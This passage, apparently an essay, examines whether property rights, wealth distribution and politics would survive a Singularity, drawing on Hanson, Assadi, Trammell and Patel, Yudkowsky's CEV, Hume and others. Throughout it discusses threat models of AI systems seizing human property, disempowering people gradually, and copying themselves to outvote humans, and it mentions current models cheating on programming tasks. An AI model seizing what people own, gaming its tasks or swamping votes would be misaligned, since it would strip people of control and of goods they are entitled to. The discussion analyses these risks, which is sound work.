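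Mark's figure is roughly the age of the Earth. Living things have competed for most of that time, but property is far more recent. His argument is good evidence that somebody will want what you have, but not that they will honour your legal claim to it.

### Why would anyone honour a title?

A property title is a record that somebody is willing to enforce. A stranger stays out of your house partly because the police would remove him. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay that mocks the idea of exchanging OpenAI shares for galaxies, describes property rights as entries in government databases. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. Similarly, a chief executive with a superintelligence that obeyed only him would be unlikely to step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him.

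A title therefore lasts only while whoever commands the most force has a reason to honour it. One possible reason is that taking property does damage. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth and machines own the rest, and that seizing the human share would destroy a fraction d of all wealth, through fighting and through lost confidence. The machines start with 1 − h and end with 1 − d, so they gain if

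d < h

If people own half of all wealth and machines own the rest, the machines gain by seizing the human half only if the seizure destroys less than half of the total. If people own 1%, a seizure that destroys 2% of the total leaves the machines worse off. A small human share is therefore safer than a large one, as long as seizing it destroys some of the total. If seizing it destroys nothing, the machines gain by taking a share of any size.

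Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, argues in a podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), that confiscating property would do a lot of damage. All the property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it up. Assadi thinks they don't because everyone else would realise they might be next, and people who expect to lose what they own have little reason to work or invest. He gives the example of Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause.

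Daniel Filan, who was interviewing Assadi, objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans, whereas people who produce nothing would be very unlike the machines that do all the work. He argued that the machines could cut out everyone who was useless and leave everyone else alone. Assadi answered with an example of three generations of AI, A, B and C. The A systems are the weakest and will one day be as obsolete as people, but they will still own their savings. If others may take the property of the useless, the A systems would be next to lose theirs, so they have a reason to oppose that rule.

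This requires progress to continue, so that every AI expects to become obsolete. An AI that could keep upgrading itself would not expect this. Assadi replied that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too, but Filan pointed out that engineers can inspect and alter an artificial mind much more easily than a brain.

Obsolete AIs could also protect themselves with a rule that covers only AIs. *On Owning Galaxies* predicts something like this. Many AIs might respect one another's claims to avoid the losses of war, but people would not be parties to the agreement. In the late nineteenth century, European governments similarly recognised one another's claims in Africa and ignored those of the Africans who lived there. Few Europeans seem to have worried that their own estates would be taken next. Property rights among the powerful survived for decades while others were dispossessed, an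 outcome Assadi thinks is unstable.

A rule that protected only AIs' property would be harder to apply if people and AIs held the same kinds of property under the same law. Assadi wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages and to own shares, land and bonds, though he doesn't think the models of early 2026 qualified. An AI that owned shares in a company alongside pensioners might hesitate to cancel only the pensioners' shares, because other shareholders would worry about their own.

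### Hanson's retirement country

Hanson defended shared law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), soon after attending a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they were missing the larger point. He argued that people choosing a new country would look for somewhere they could prosper without fearing for their lives or property, rather than consult a survey of its people's values. While robots are not vastly more capable than us, he wrote, we should want them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because they would make good partners.

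Hanson thinks that once robots are far more capable, we will be like people choosing where to retire, who have few skills to offer and mainly need the locals to respect property. If the robots use the same law with us as among themselves, our "retirement income" should buy us a comfortable, if not central, place in their world.

One advantage of rules, which Hanson's essay leaves out, is that outsiders can check whether they are followed. An inspector can find out whether a company dumped waste in a river much more easily than whether it cares about rivers. People may likewise be able to tell whether a superintelligence pays its debts even if they cannot tell what it wants.

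But the comparison with retirement makes our position look safer than it would be. Retirees can leave a country that starts robbing them, and their own government may object on their behalf. The locals also have a reason to protect retirees, since they expect to grow old themselves. One of Hanson's readers asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law should not give them other good values too. Another thought that mutual respect for law might develop among many competing robots but not under a singleton, a single mind that rules alone. A singleton would have no rivals to keep the peace with, so Hanson's main reason for it to maintain a legal order would not apply.

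In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Scott Alexander gave a different reason to expect property to last. AI companies train their models to follow a published specification that prohibits, among other things, breaking national laws. He argued that a superintelligence that followed such a document as intended would leave property alone, and governments and companies would carry on. Other readers objected that current models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they have not absorbed their instructions. Alexander accepted that no current method works in every situation, but he thought that if people survive, somebody will have found one that does.

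Even a superintelligence that cared about everyone's interests might not protect present fortunes. *On Owning Galaxies* points out that it would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. Today's owners would be safest with a machine that obeyed today's law whether or not it was fair. But a much cleverer trading partner could still persuade them to sign their property away legally.

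### If the law held, who would own the future?

The debate about capital after AGI mostly assumes that property rights hold. L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, argues that capital will then matter more than ever. Today money is a poor substitute for talent, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to sell their talent. After AGI, anyone with enough computers could copy a brilliant AI as many times as needed. Most people would lose their main source of influence, which is that others need their work. Alexander summarises the consequences in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn about the same return, so the rich would stay rich and nobody could work their way up.

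Trammell and Patel think inequality would keep growing. The French economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. For example, if a few families own all the wells in a desert, and digging twice as many cuts the price of water to a third, the families' combined income falls by a third and people who buy water benefit. Tools have worked similarly, because extra hammers are of little use without extra workers. Full automation would remove this check, because machines would no longer need workers. If doubling the number of robots cut the rent on each by only 5%, their owners' combined income would rise by 90%.

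Differences in how much people save would then lead to large gaps in wealth. Suppose two people each inherit $1 million and earn 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of the return and the other reinvests 50%, so their fortunes grow at 18% and 10% a year. After fifty years the first is 33 times as rich as the second, and after a century more than 1,100 times as rich.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of it, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The American figure could rise further, because poorer Americans who own anything often own a cheap house, which would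 contribute nothing to an automated economy. Share ownership has a coefficient above 0.9, and 42% of Americans own no shares. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up, since they have grown quickly by putting cheap labour to better use.

They propose a steeply progressive global tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They admit that people would then save less, which would slow growth in an economy that grew by accumulating machines. Owners could also move their capital to countries with lower taxes, and higher returns would let them do so faster. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the other after most of a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at 100%. Robots that need no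 local workers could even operate at sea or in space.

Land and other natural resources are easier to tax because nobody can move them, but they account for only about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel note that this share would presumably rise towards 100% once solar panels and robot factories filled the world, which may take a long time. An economy that doubled every month would reach that point much sooner, so after a fast Singularity a tax on resources might raise enough to limit inequality, if somebody could enforce it.

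### How owners could lose without theft

A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author commented that capital will probably end up in the hands of AIs, so the human share will fall to roughly zero. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* explains how this could happen peacefully, using the example of the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners understood less well than industrialists did.

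Investors today could try to own a little of everything, but index funds cover established companies, and new ones often account for most of the growth. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Small losses to new AI owners would add up. If they captured 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share would halve after 69 rounds. If they captured half, it would fall below 1% after seven. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter, so these losses would happen sooner. Human shareholders might also have little say in companies whose AI managers knew far more than they did.

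Readers disputed the example. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that we notice the families that survived. In the eighteenth century perhaps 3 to 4 million of Europe's 170 to 190 million people were nobles, and very few of their descendants live on rent from land. A third reader raised the more serious objection that people might have AIs that faithfully served them, as if the aristocrats had owned a tenth of the capital and a tenth of all industrialists had also been devoted to enriching them. The dilution argument, like the argument about theft, therefore depends on whether machines do what their owners want.

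People's living standards can rise even as their share of the economy falls. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago, and argues that people who keep some capital might likewise become much richer while losing control of the economy.

### Is a permanent class of owners likely?

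Alexander has responded twice to the fear of a permanent upper class. In his reply to Rudolf, he suggested that voters who accept billionaires for the sake of economic growth might be less generous to "immortal unemployed plutocrats", and he thought governments were quite likely to tax them. He also pointed out that there are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, which is more than 130 million stars per billionaire. Billionaires who wanted to settle those stars would need settlers, and might have to offer good conditions to attract them.

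The largest wealth gap might be between generations. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of that income has $25 million a year later, and people born after the boom could never catch up.

By early 2026, some people in Silicon Valley worried that they had only a few years left to escape a "permanent underclass". Scott Alexander responded in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks nearly all outcomes are either annihilation or abundance for everyone, with only "a tiny shoreline" between them where a few oligarchs take everything. Even then, he argues, people would be fine. Dario Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander advises people to do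 something worthwhile instead of trying to escape the underclass. His example is Veronica, who is said to have offered Jesus a cloth to wipe his face and is still remembered, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem is forgotten.

The joke's serious point is that a tiny part of an enormous fortune could support everyone, but that doesn't mean the owners would give it away. One man's pledge is weak evidence about how other oligarchs would treat strangers, particularly those who could no longer do anything for them. Trammell and Patel describe a mechanism that would concentrate ownership, while Alexander does not estimate how narrow the shoreline is.

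### Should anyone save for it?

Musk has told people not to bother saving for retirement because it "won't matter", according to Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement*. One reader of Rudolf's essay defended a more careful version of this advice. When people like him say that money won't matter, he explained, they don't mean that the economy will have no money. They mean that saving now to spend after AGI is a bad plan. He gave several reasons:

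- People might lose control of the machines, or a war over AGI might kill the saver.
- Whoever controlled the machines might redistribute wealth, or hand it to their own favourites.
- Even savings that survived would add little to the saver's life, because someone who owned a whole planet would hardly be happier than someone who owned half of one.
- Savers who hoped to influence the future would be competing with nearly all the world's wealth, whereas very few people spend money on influencing AI today.

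Rudolf agreed this was probably right, and said his essay was about power rather than personal finance. Another reader doubted that half a planet would be nearly as good as a whole one, because if people could live as long as their energy lasted, twice the energy would let them live twice as long.

Whether to give or save depends partly on numbers that nobody knows well. A third reader guessed that world wealth is about $500 trillion, which makes $1 million two parts in a billion of it. Few people spend on the far future, so a careful saver might eventually have ten times that share of influence over it, or two parts in a hundred million. The reader also guessed that an extra $10 billion spent on AI safety now would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. At that rate, $1 million would reduce the risk by one in a million, which is fifty times the saver's share of influence.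 Different guesses could reverse the result.

Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future to start early, buy into private AI companies and take unusual risks, though they warn that most people who try this will go bust. Alexander prefers index funds to picking winners. He also expects land on Earth and authentic old art, both of which Hibbard listed, to gain value. He is wary of cryptocurrency because superintelligences could invent a better one.

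All of this concerns savings that last until a Singularity. For most people, the more important possibility is that it comes late or never, as Thorstad expects. People who follow Musk's advice not to save for retirement may then be poor in old age, which is worse than having spent less when younger to save money that turns out to be useless.

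## Would there still be politics?

Whether anyone's property lasts through a Singularity depends largely on politics, meaning who makes the rules and who can enforce them. But several writers have described futures in which politics ends because nobody has anything left to fight over, one wise mind decides for everyone, or events move too fast for committees to keep up.

### Nothing left to fight over

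In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a world where nature gave everyone all they could want without work. He thought people there would never have thought of justice, by which he mainly meant rules about property and promises, because nobody has reason to claim a thing they can replace by reaching out a hand. He noted that nobody owns the air, and that where land is plentiful and water is rare, people may own water but not land.

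Hume thought perfect kindness would have the same effect. If I cared about my neighbour's interests as much as my own, we would not need to mark the boundary between our land, and close families already come near to this. Desperate need also suspends the rules of property, as when shipwrecked sailors grab whatever will keep them afloat. Property therefore has a place only when goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately selfish, conditions that philosophers call the circumstances of justice.

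This is a good argument about property in anything truly unlimited. It is a weaker argument about politics, because people also have to make decisions that have nothing to do with sharing out goods. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has described a separate pair of "circumstances of politics", neither of which requires a shortage: people feel they need a common decision, and they disagree about what it should be. *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (Latham-Gambi, 2020) examines these closely.

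Latham-Gambi also distinguishes conflict from disagreement. If two people both want the last biscuit, their interests conflict, and a second biscuit would solve the problem. They disagree only if each thinks he ought to have it. People can agree to differ about what an ideal society would be like, but not about what they are going to do together.

Perfect kindness would not remove such disagreements either. In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1995) rejected James Madison's claim that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Angels could all be trying to do right and still disagree about how a moral principle applies to a particular case. They might agree to accept an arbitrator's rulings, but an angel who valued something else more than agreement would refuse to promise this, or would break the promise when that value was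 at stake. Kavka thought an arbitrator who could force that angel to comply would in effect be a government. His argument would also apply to a world of well-meaning superintelligences with different moral views.

### The administration of things

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, predicted in *Anti-Dühring* (1877) that industrial abundance would allow the state to die out. He saw the state as the means by which a ruling class holds down the people it exploits. Classes existed, he thought, because societies used to produce barely more than they needed, so most people had to work all the time and the few who didn't took charge of government, law and science. Modern industry could produce plenty for everyone, so once society as a whole owned the factories, there would be no class to hold down, and "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things".

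Guy Mor argues in *Whither the State?* that Marx and Engels called two different theories the abolition of the state. In 1843 Marx wanted to end the separation between the state and the rest of society. Delegates would have to follow their electors' instructions, and a legislator would represent other people only as a shoemaker does, by doing a job the community needs. That would mean more politics, with more people taking part. Only the later theory, in which governing gradually shrinks to administration, implies that politics ends.

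But administering things usually means choosing between people, as in the valley where half the residents wanted a reservoir. Hal Draper, an American Marxist writer, traced the phrase "the administration of things" to the early French socialist Saint-Simon. Saint-Simon's plans were so despotic that Draper thought they amounted to administering men as if they were things.

Engels's conclusion also follows partly from his definition. If a state is defined as a tool of class rule, it ends when classes do, but whoever allocates the electricity still makes decisions that bind everyone. Experience since 1877 does not favour him, though it is an imperfect test because classes have survived. He thought production was already high enough to abolish classes. Rich countries now produce many times more per person, and their governments' spending has grown from about a tenth of national income to about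 two-fifths. A Singularity might also create a new class division, between people and machines.

### Could one mind decide for everyone?

A benevolent superintelligence might settle disagreements that people cannot. The best-known plan for one, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), proposes that the first superintelligence should do what humankind would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together.

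Yudkowsky wanted the machine to work out what we are really after. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. The machine would have to make the same kind of judgment on far harder questions.

The machine would then have to combine billions of people's wishes. Yudkowsky proposed weighting them rather than taking a simple majority vote. A wish would count for more if many people shared it, if they felt strongly about it, and if it did not contradict their other wishes. It would count for less if the machine could not predict it reliably, or could not easily explain it to the person who was supposed to have it. He also wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes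 were too chaotic to work with, the machine should stop and call a programmer.

The result depends heavily on how the machine combines people's wishes. Yudkowsky said that a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Suppose that out of every hundred people, sixty want something with a strength of 1, ten oppose it with a strength of 7, and the rest don't care. If the machine adds up strengths, the ten win by 70 to 60. If it counts heads, the sixty win. If it caps each person's strength at 5, the sixty win by 60 to 50. People's wishes are the same in all three cases. The machine can't choose a rule by asking people what they want, because it would already need a rule to combine their answers.

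Even clear and equally strong preferences sometimes fail to combine into a consistent group ranking. Suppose a third of humanity ranks settling the stars first, improving the Earth second and building virtual worlds last. Another third ranks the Earth first, virtual worlds second and the stars last. The rest rank virtual worlds first, the stars second and the Earth last. Two-thirds then prefer the stars to the Earth, two-thirds prefer the Earth to virtual worlds, and two-thirds prefer virtual worlds to the stars. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

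Another question is whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive at the time and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He was troubled by the case of infants. A machine that worked only from the mind of a six-month-old might turn it into a strange "super-infant", because the parents, not the baby, want it to grow into an ordinary adult.

He knew that his plan did not escape such choices, and wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He treated the plan as only a first step, in which the machine would find out what procedure people would like to replace it with. He hoped that most reasonable starting points would lead to the same end, but accepted that they might not. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later and more modest version, in which the machine acts only where most people's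 extrapolated wishes would agree. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, for example. Where people's wishes differed, they would still have to settle the matter themselves.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard doubted that the wishes would agree, since the machine could predict only a range of possible futures, and perhaps no single set of wishes would fit them all. If the machine then declined to act, nothing would stop somebody else from building a superintelligence with other aims. Hibbard also thought Yudkowsky had ignored politics before the Singularity. He thought well-funded companies or government departments would probably get there first, and that the government would take over any small group's project that succeeded. He compared this to the treatment of George Davida, a computer scientist whom, by Hibbard's account, the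 American government threatened with prison after he tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

To address the problem of rival builders, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were clever and cautious enough to succeed, and who were afraid of ruining the future of Islam by their own mistake. If they asked what advice they would want an atheist programmer to follow, they might decide that he should include the whole world's wishes, and then see that they should do the same. The argument works only on people who fear they may be wrong, and gives no reason to change course to someone who is sure of his cause or just wants to rule.

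### Would human institutions be too slow?

Hanson forecast in IEEE Spectrum that fast machine minds in positions of authority "would marginalize slow bureaucratic human committees, regulators, and the like". The European Union's AI Act, for example, took forty months from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. An economy that doubled every month would grow about a trillionfold in that time. To a mind that thought a thousand times as fast as a person, the wait would feel like more than 3,300 years.

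This is a strong argument that committees of people would lose control of events, but it doesn't show that binding decisions would stop. Hanson's own forecast puts some minds in authority, and other fast minds could dispute their authority at the same speed. A debate that felt to them like a month would be over in about 43 minutes.

Slow decision-makers can also govern faster ones by making rules in advance. A parliament can set an inflation target for its central bank without voting on each trade, and stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall too far. People could keep some influence this way if the machines obeyed the rules and people could revise the rules before they were badly out of date.

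### Decisions that bind everyone

However rich people are, some decisions bind everyone, such as which minds anybody may create or alter. Suppose I think it is wrong to build a mind that enjoys being a slave. Giving me a planet where nobody does this will not satisfy me if you still do it on yours. Our aims conflict even though neither of us is short of anything. More wealth might make the conflict worse, since you could then build more of these minds.

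In a 2006 email debate with Hanson, the bioethicist James Hughes responded to a suggestion that a friendly superintelligence could keep uploads and ordinary humans in separate regions and forbid them to interfere with each other. He pointed out that countries that promise not to invade one another already have this problem. There are sometimes good reasons to intervene, as when a country threatens others or abuses its own people, and somebody has to decide when. A machine with enough power to enforce the borders would be a benevolent monarch if it answered to nobody, or part of a democratic world government if people could replace it.

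Separation would work well for matters that stay local, such as what music people play or whether they use money, but not for a self-copying machine that could spread to other regions or a plan to dismantle Mercury.

### One mind, 100 million votes

Voting is the usual way to settle such disputes, but it depends on nobody being able to manufacture voters. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman warn that one person, one vote would break down if digital minds could copy themselves. A mind that copied itself 100 million times would outvote Britain, which has fewer than 50 million registered voters.

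If a digital mind could copy itself and each copy could vote, it would need 27 doublings to reach a majority of about 100 million votes. At one doubling every ten minutes, that would take four and a half hours. If each copy cost $1 an hour to run and needed ten minutes to vote, the votes would cost about $17 million, less than half of what British law lets one party spend on a general election campaign.

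A country could count the copies differently, but every counting rule has its own difficulty. The table uses a hypothetical country with 40 million human voters and one mind whose 100 million copies all vote the same way.

| Rule | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | The copies have 71% of the vote | Whoever can afford the most copies wins |
| One vote for each original person | The copies have one vote between them | A copy that has lived its own life for centuries has almost no say |
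| One vote for each mind that is at least 18 | Nothing changes until the copies turn 18 | A copy that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person lives 18 years in under a week |
| Two chambers, one for each of the first two rules | Each side can block the other | Nothing passes without both |

Hughes suggested two chambers, "one based on personalities and the other on bodies", though he admitted he did not know the answer and found the prospect very troubling. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately because they would soon grow apart, but he didn't think anyone should feel very confident about this.

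A society can't easily vote on which rule to adopt, because the result would depend on whether the copies could vote. Yudkowsky's plan has the same problem, since it starts from the wishes of the people alive at the time.

### Can a forecast hide a political choice?

Hanson and Hughes mainly disagreed about whether an economist's forecast can be neutral. In his book *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes called the world of cheap copies and low wages in Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied that he had only tried to describe what would happen. Economists usually begin with the simplest model, which tends to have little regulation, and then vary it to see what different policies would do. Hanson said that starting with such a model does not mean recommending little regulation.

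Hughes thought Hanson's essay treated unlimited copying as inevitable and mentioned taxes only as a concession to political unrest. Hanson had written that nothing could keep uploads' wages well above their running costs except preventing most of them from existing. Hughes asked why the same wasn't true of people, whose wages also depend on laws about safety, hours and minimum pay. He accepted that such laws would mean fewer uploads, just as laws that sent children to school instead of to work had made having children less profitable. He proposed requiring every upload to spend at least 30% of its computing time on itself.

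Hanson answered with an example. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Legally they would cost him $1 million a year, but he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would not complain. To stop him, a government might have to inspect every computer able to run an upload efficiently. It would also have to prevent other countries from offering "free wage zones", which would require some form of global government. Hughes agreed that global government would be needed. He thought that better technology could make enforcement cheap, as cameras do for speeding, and that voters should then decide how much surveillance they would accept.

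Hanson is right that if anyone may copy uploads, wages will fall towards the cost of running the copies. This forecast hides a political choice only when people leave out the condition, as Hughes feared. But Hanson also guessed that regulation could not raise uploads' pay above about ten times its unregulated level. That guess depends on what governments can enforce and what people will tolerate, which economic theory alone cannot determine.

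They also disagreed about who should count. Hanson asked Hughes which of the poor he wanted to help. Uploads with many copies would have the lowest income per head, although each clan of copies might be rich as a whole. Humans would be far richer per head than any upload, so taxing uploads to help unemployed humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Hughes replied that he would take from the rich and give to the poor, whatever their number or form, but he didn't say whom he counted as poor.

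Hanson thought that creating lives worth living was good, so a policy that raised pay by preventing copies would deprive the uploads that were never made of such lives. Hughes replied that only people who already exist have rights. Using the earlier figures, an economist can calculate that 1,000 units of energy would support ten minds in comfort or a thousand at subsistence. The choice between them depends on whether the other 990 minds have any claim to exist, a moral question that some political body would have to settle.

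### Politics without people

Politics might also continue with people having little influence over it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, do the work and serve as soldiers and officials, so a government that ignores them too much risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. If AI took over these roles, even without rebelling, people might keep the vote but lose much of what has made governments respect it.

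In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd received orders to fire on crowds of protesters. Some obeyed, but within days much of the garrison had joined the protesters, and the Tsar fell. Machine soldiers would refuse such an order only if somebody had designed them to. Governments also depend on people for money. Rich countries get about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come out of wages.

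Scott Alexander describes a similar mechanism in Astral Codex Ten. A modern country needs educated, mobile and fairly independent workers to be rich and powerful. Once those workers have enough power, they demand democracy and then a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour would remove a major reason for governments to meet these demands, though he expects existing democracies to last at least a while.

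Dependence clearly isn't enough to make rulers listen. Slave owners depended on their slaves, and the Soviet government needed its workers as much as any other government did. These cases don't refute Kulveit and his colleagues, who claim only that dependence is part of the reason rulers listen. But the cases do suggest that the right to organise, vote and complain matters a great deal too. Those rights might survive for a time even if rulers no longer depended on people.

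Norway is a more encouraging case. Its government has remained democratic and shares its enormous oil income widely. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and pay taxes. Norway shows that good institutions can survive one large source of income that does not depend on citizens. Nobody has tested whether they would survive if the government needed nothing from its citizens.

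People might also use AI to defend themselves. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, voters could notice that they were losing influence and organise to stop it. Alexander points out that if several companies and governments had powerful AI and none could overpower the rest, a coup would be as hard to organise as it is today, and ordinary democratic rules could continue. This is the strongest of the three objections, but it depends on the AIs being loyal to voters and not only to the people who run companies and governments.

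Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, since society requires some degree of equality. They could own nothing, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". He noted that Europeans had imagined themselves so far above the people of the Americas that they threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity.

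On this view, superintelligences of roughly equal strength would have politics among themselves, but we would have no part in it, just as farm animals have no say when parliaments debate their welfare. A weak group can still have influence if some of the strong care about it. In Hume's comparison, men had enough force to keep women in subjection, but women could usually win over enough men to break the alliance and gain a share of its privileges.

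### Could people settle the rules in advance?

People have influence now, so they might use it to settle how the later world is governed. Small decisions could matter a great deal if machines keep following them. Alexander suggests asking what an AI company's written instructions tell its models to do when the company and the government disagree. If the White House sent a polite letter asking the company to put the government first, agreeing would be a decision about who rules, made without a vote. Alexander thinks it would be easy to agree now, but that doing so "might have cosmic ramifications later on".

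Early rules can last a long time. In 1787 the framers of the American constitution gave every state two senators and provided that no state could lose its equal vote without its own consent. California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming and the same number of senators. But the framers could not have foreseen most of what the Senate has done since, including voting to abolish slavery, which their constitution protected.

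Other early rules disappear once they become expensive. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' profits at a hundred times their investment, with everything above that going to a non-profit. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, but the company dropped the cap in 2025, well before any Singularity. A rule can settle the future only if those who would gain by changing it are unable to. A singleton whose goals never changed could enforce a rule indefinitely. In a world of many independent minds, a rule would last only while enough of them wanted to keep it.

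The ability to fix rules permanently is also dangerous. Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the future his machine was about to create and stop it if it was horrifying. He asked how an American of 1800 would have judged the year 2000. Even many people who opposed slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought any good future would contain something that horrified us too, so letting people today veto the future might prevent the improvements that later people would value most.

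For that reason he wanted a starting procedure that later generations could replace. He rejected having the machine grant each person's own wishes, because no collective decision could then change that arrangement, whereas a collective procedure could still choose to leave individuals alone. But a replaceable procedure must still specify who may replace it. If every mind has an equal say, a mind that can make 100 million copies of itself in an afternoon can gain enough votes to rewrite the rules that day. People would have to agree on how to count copies before copying became easy.
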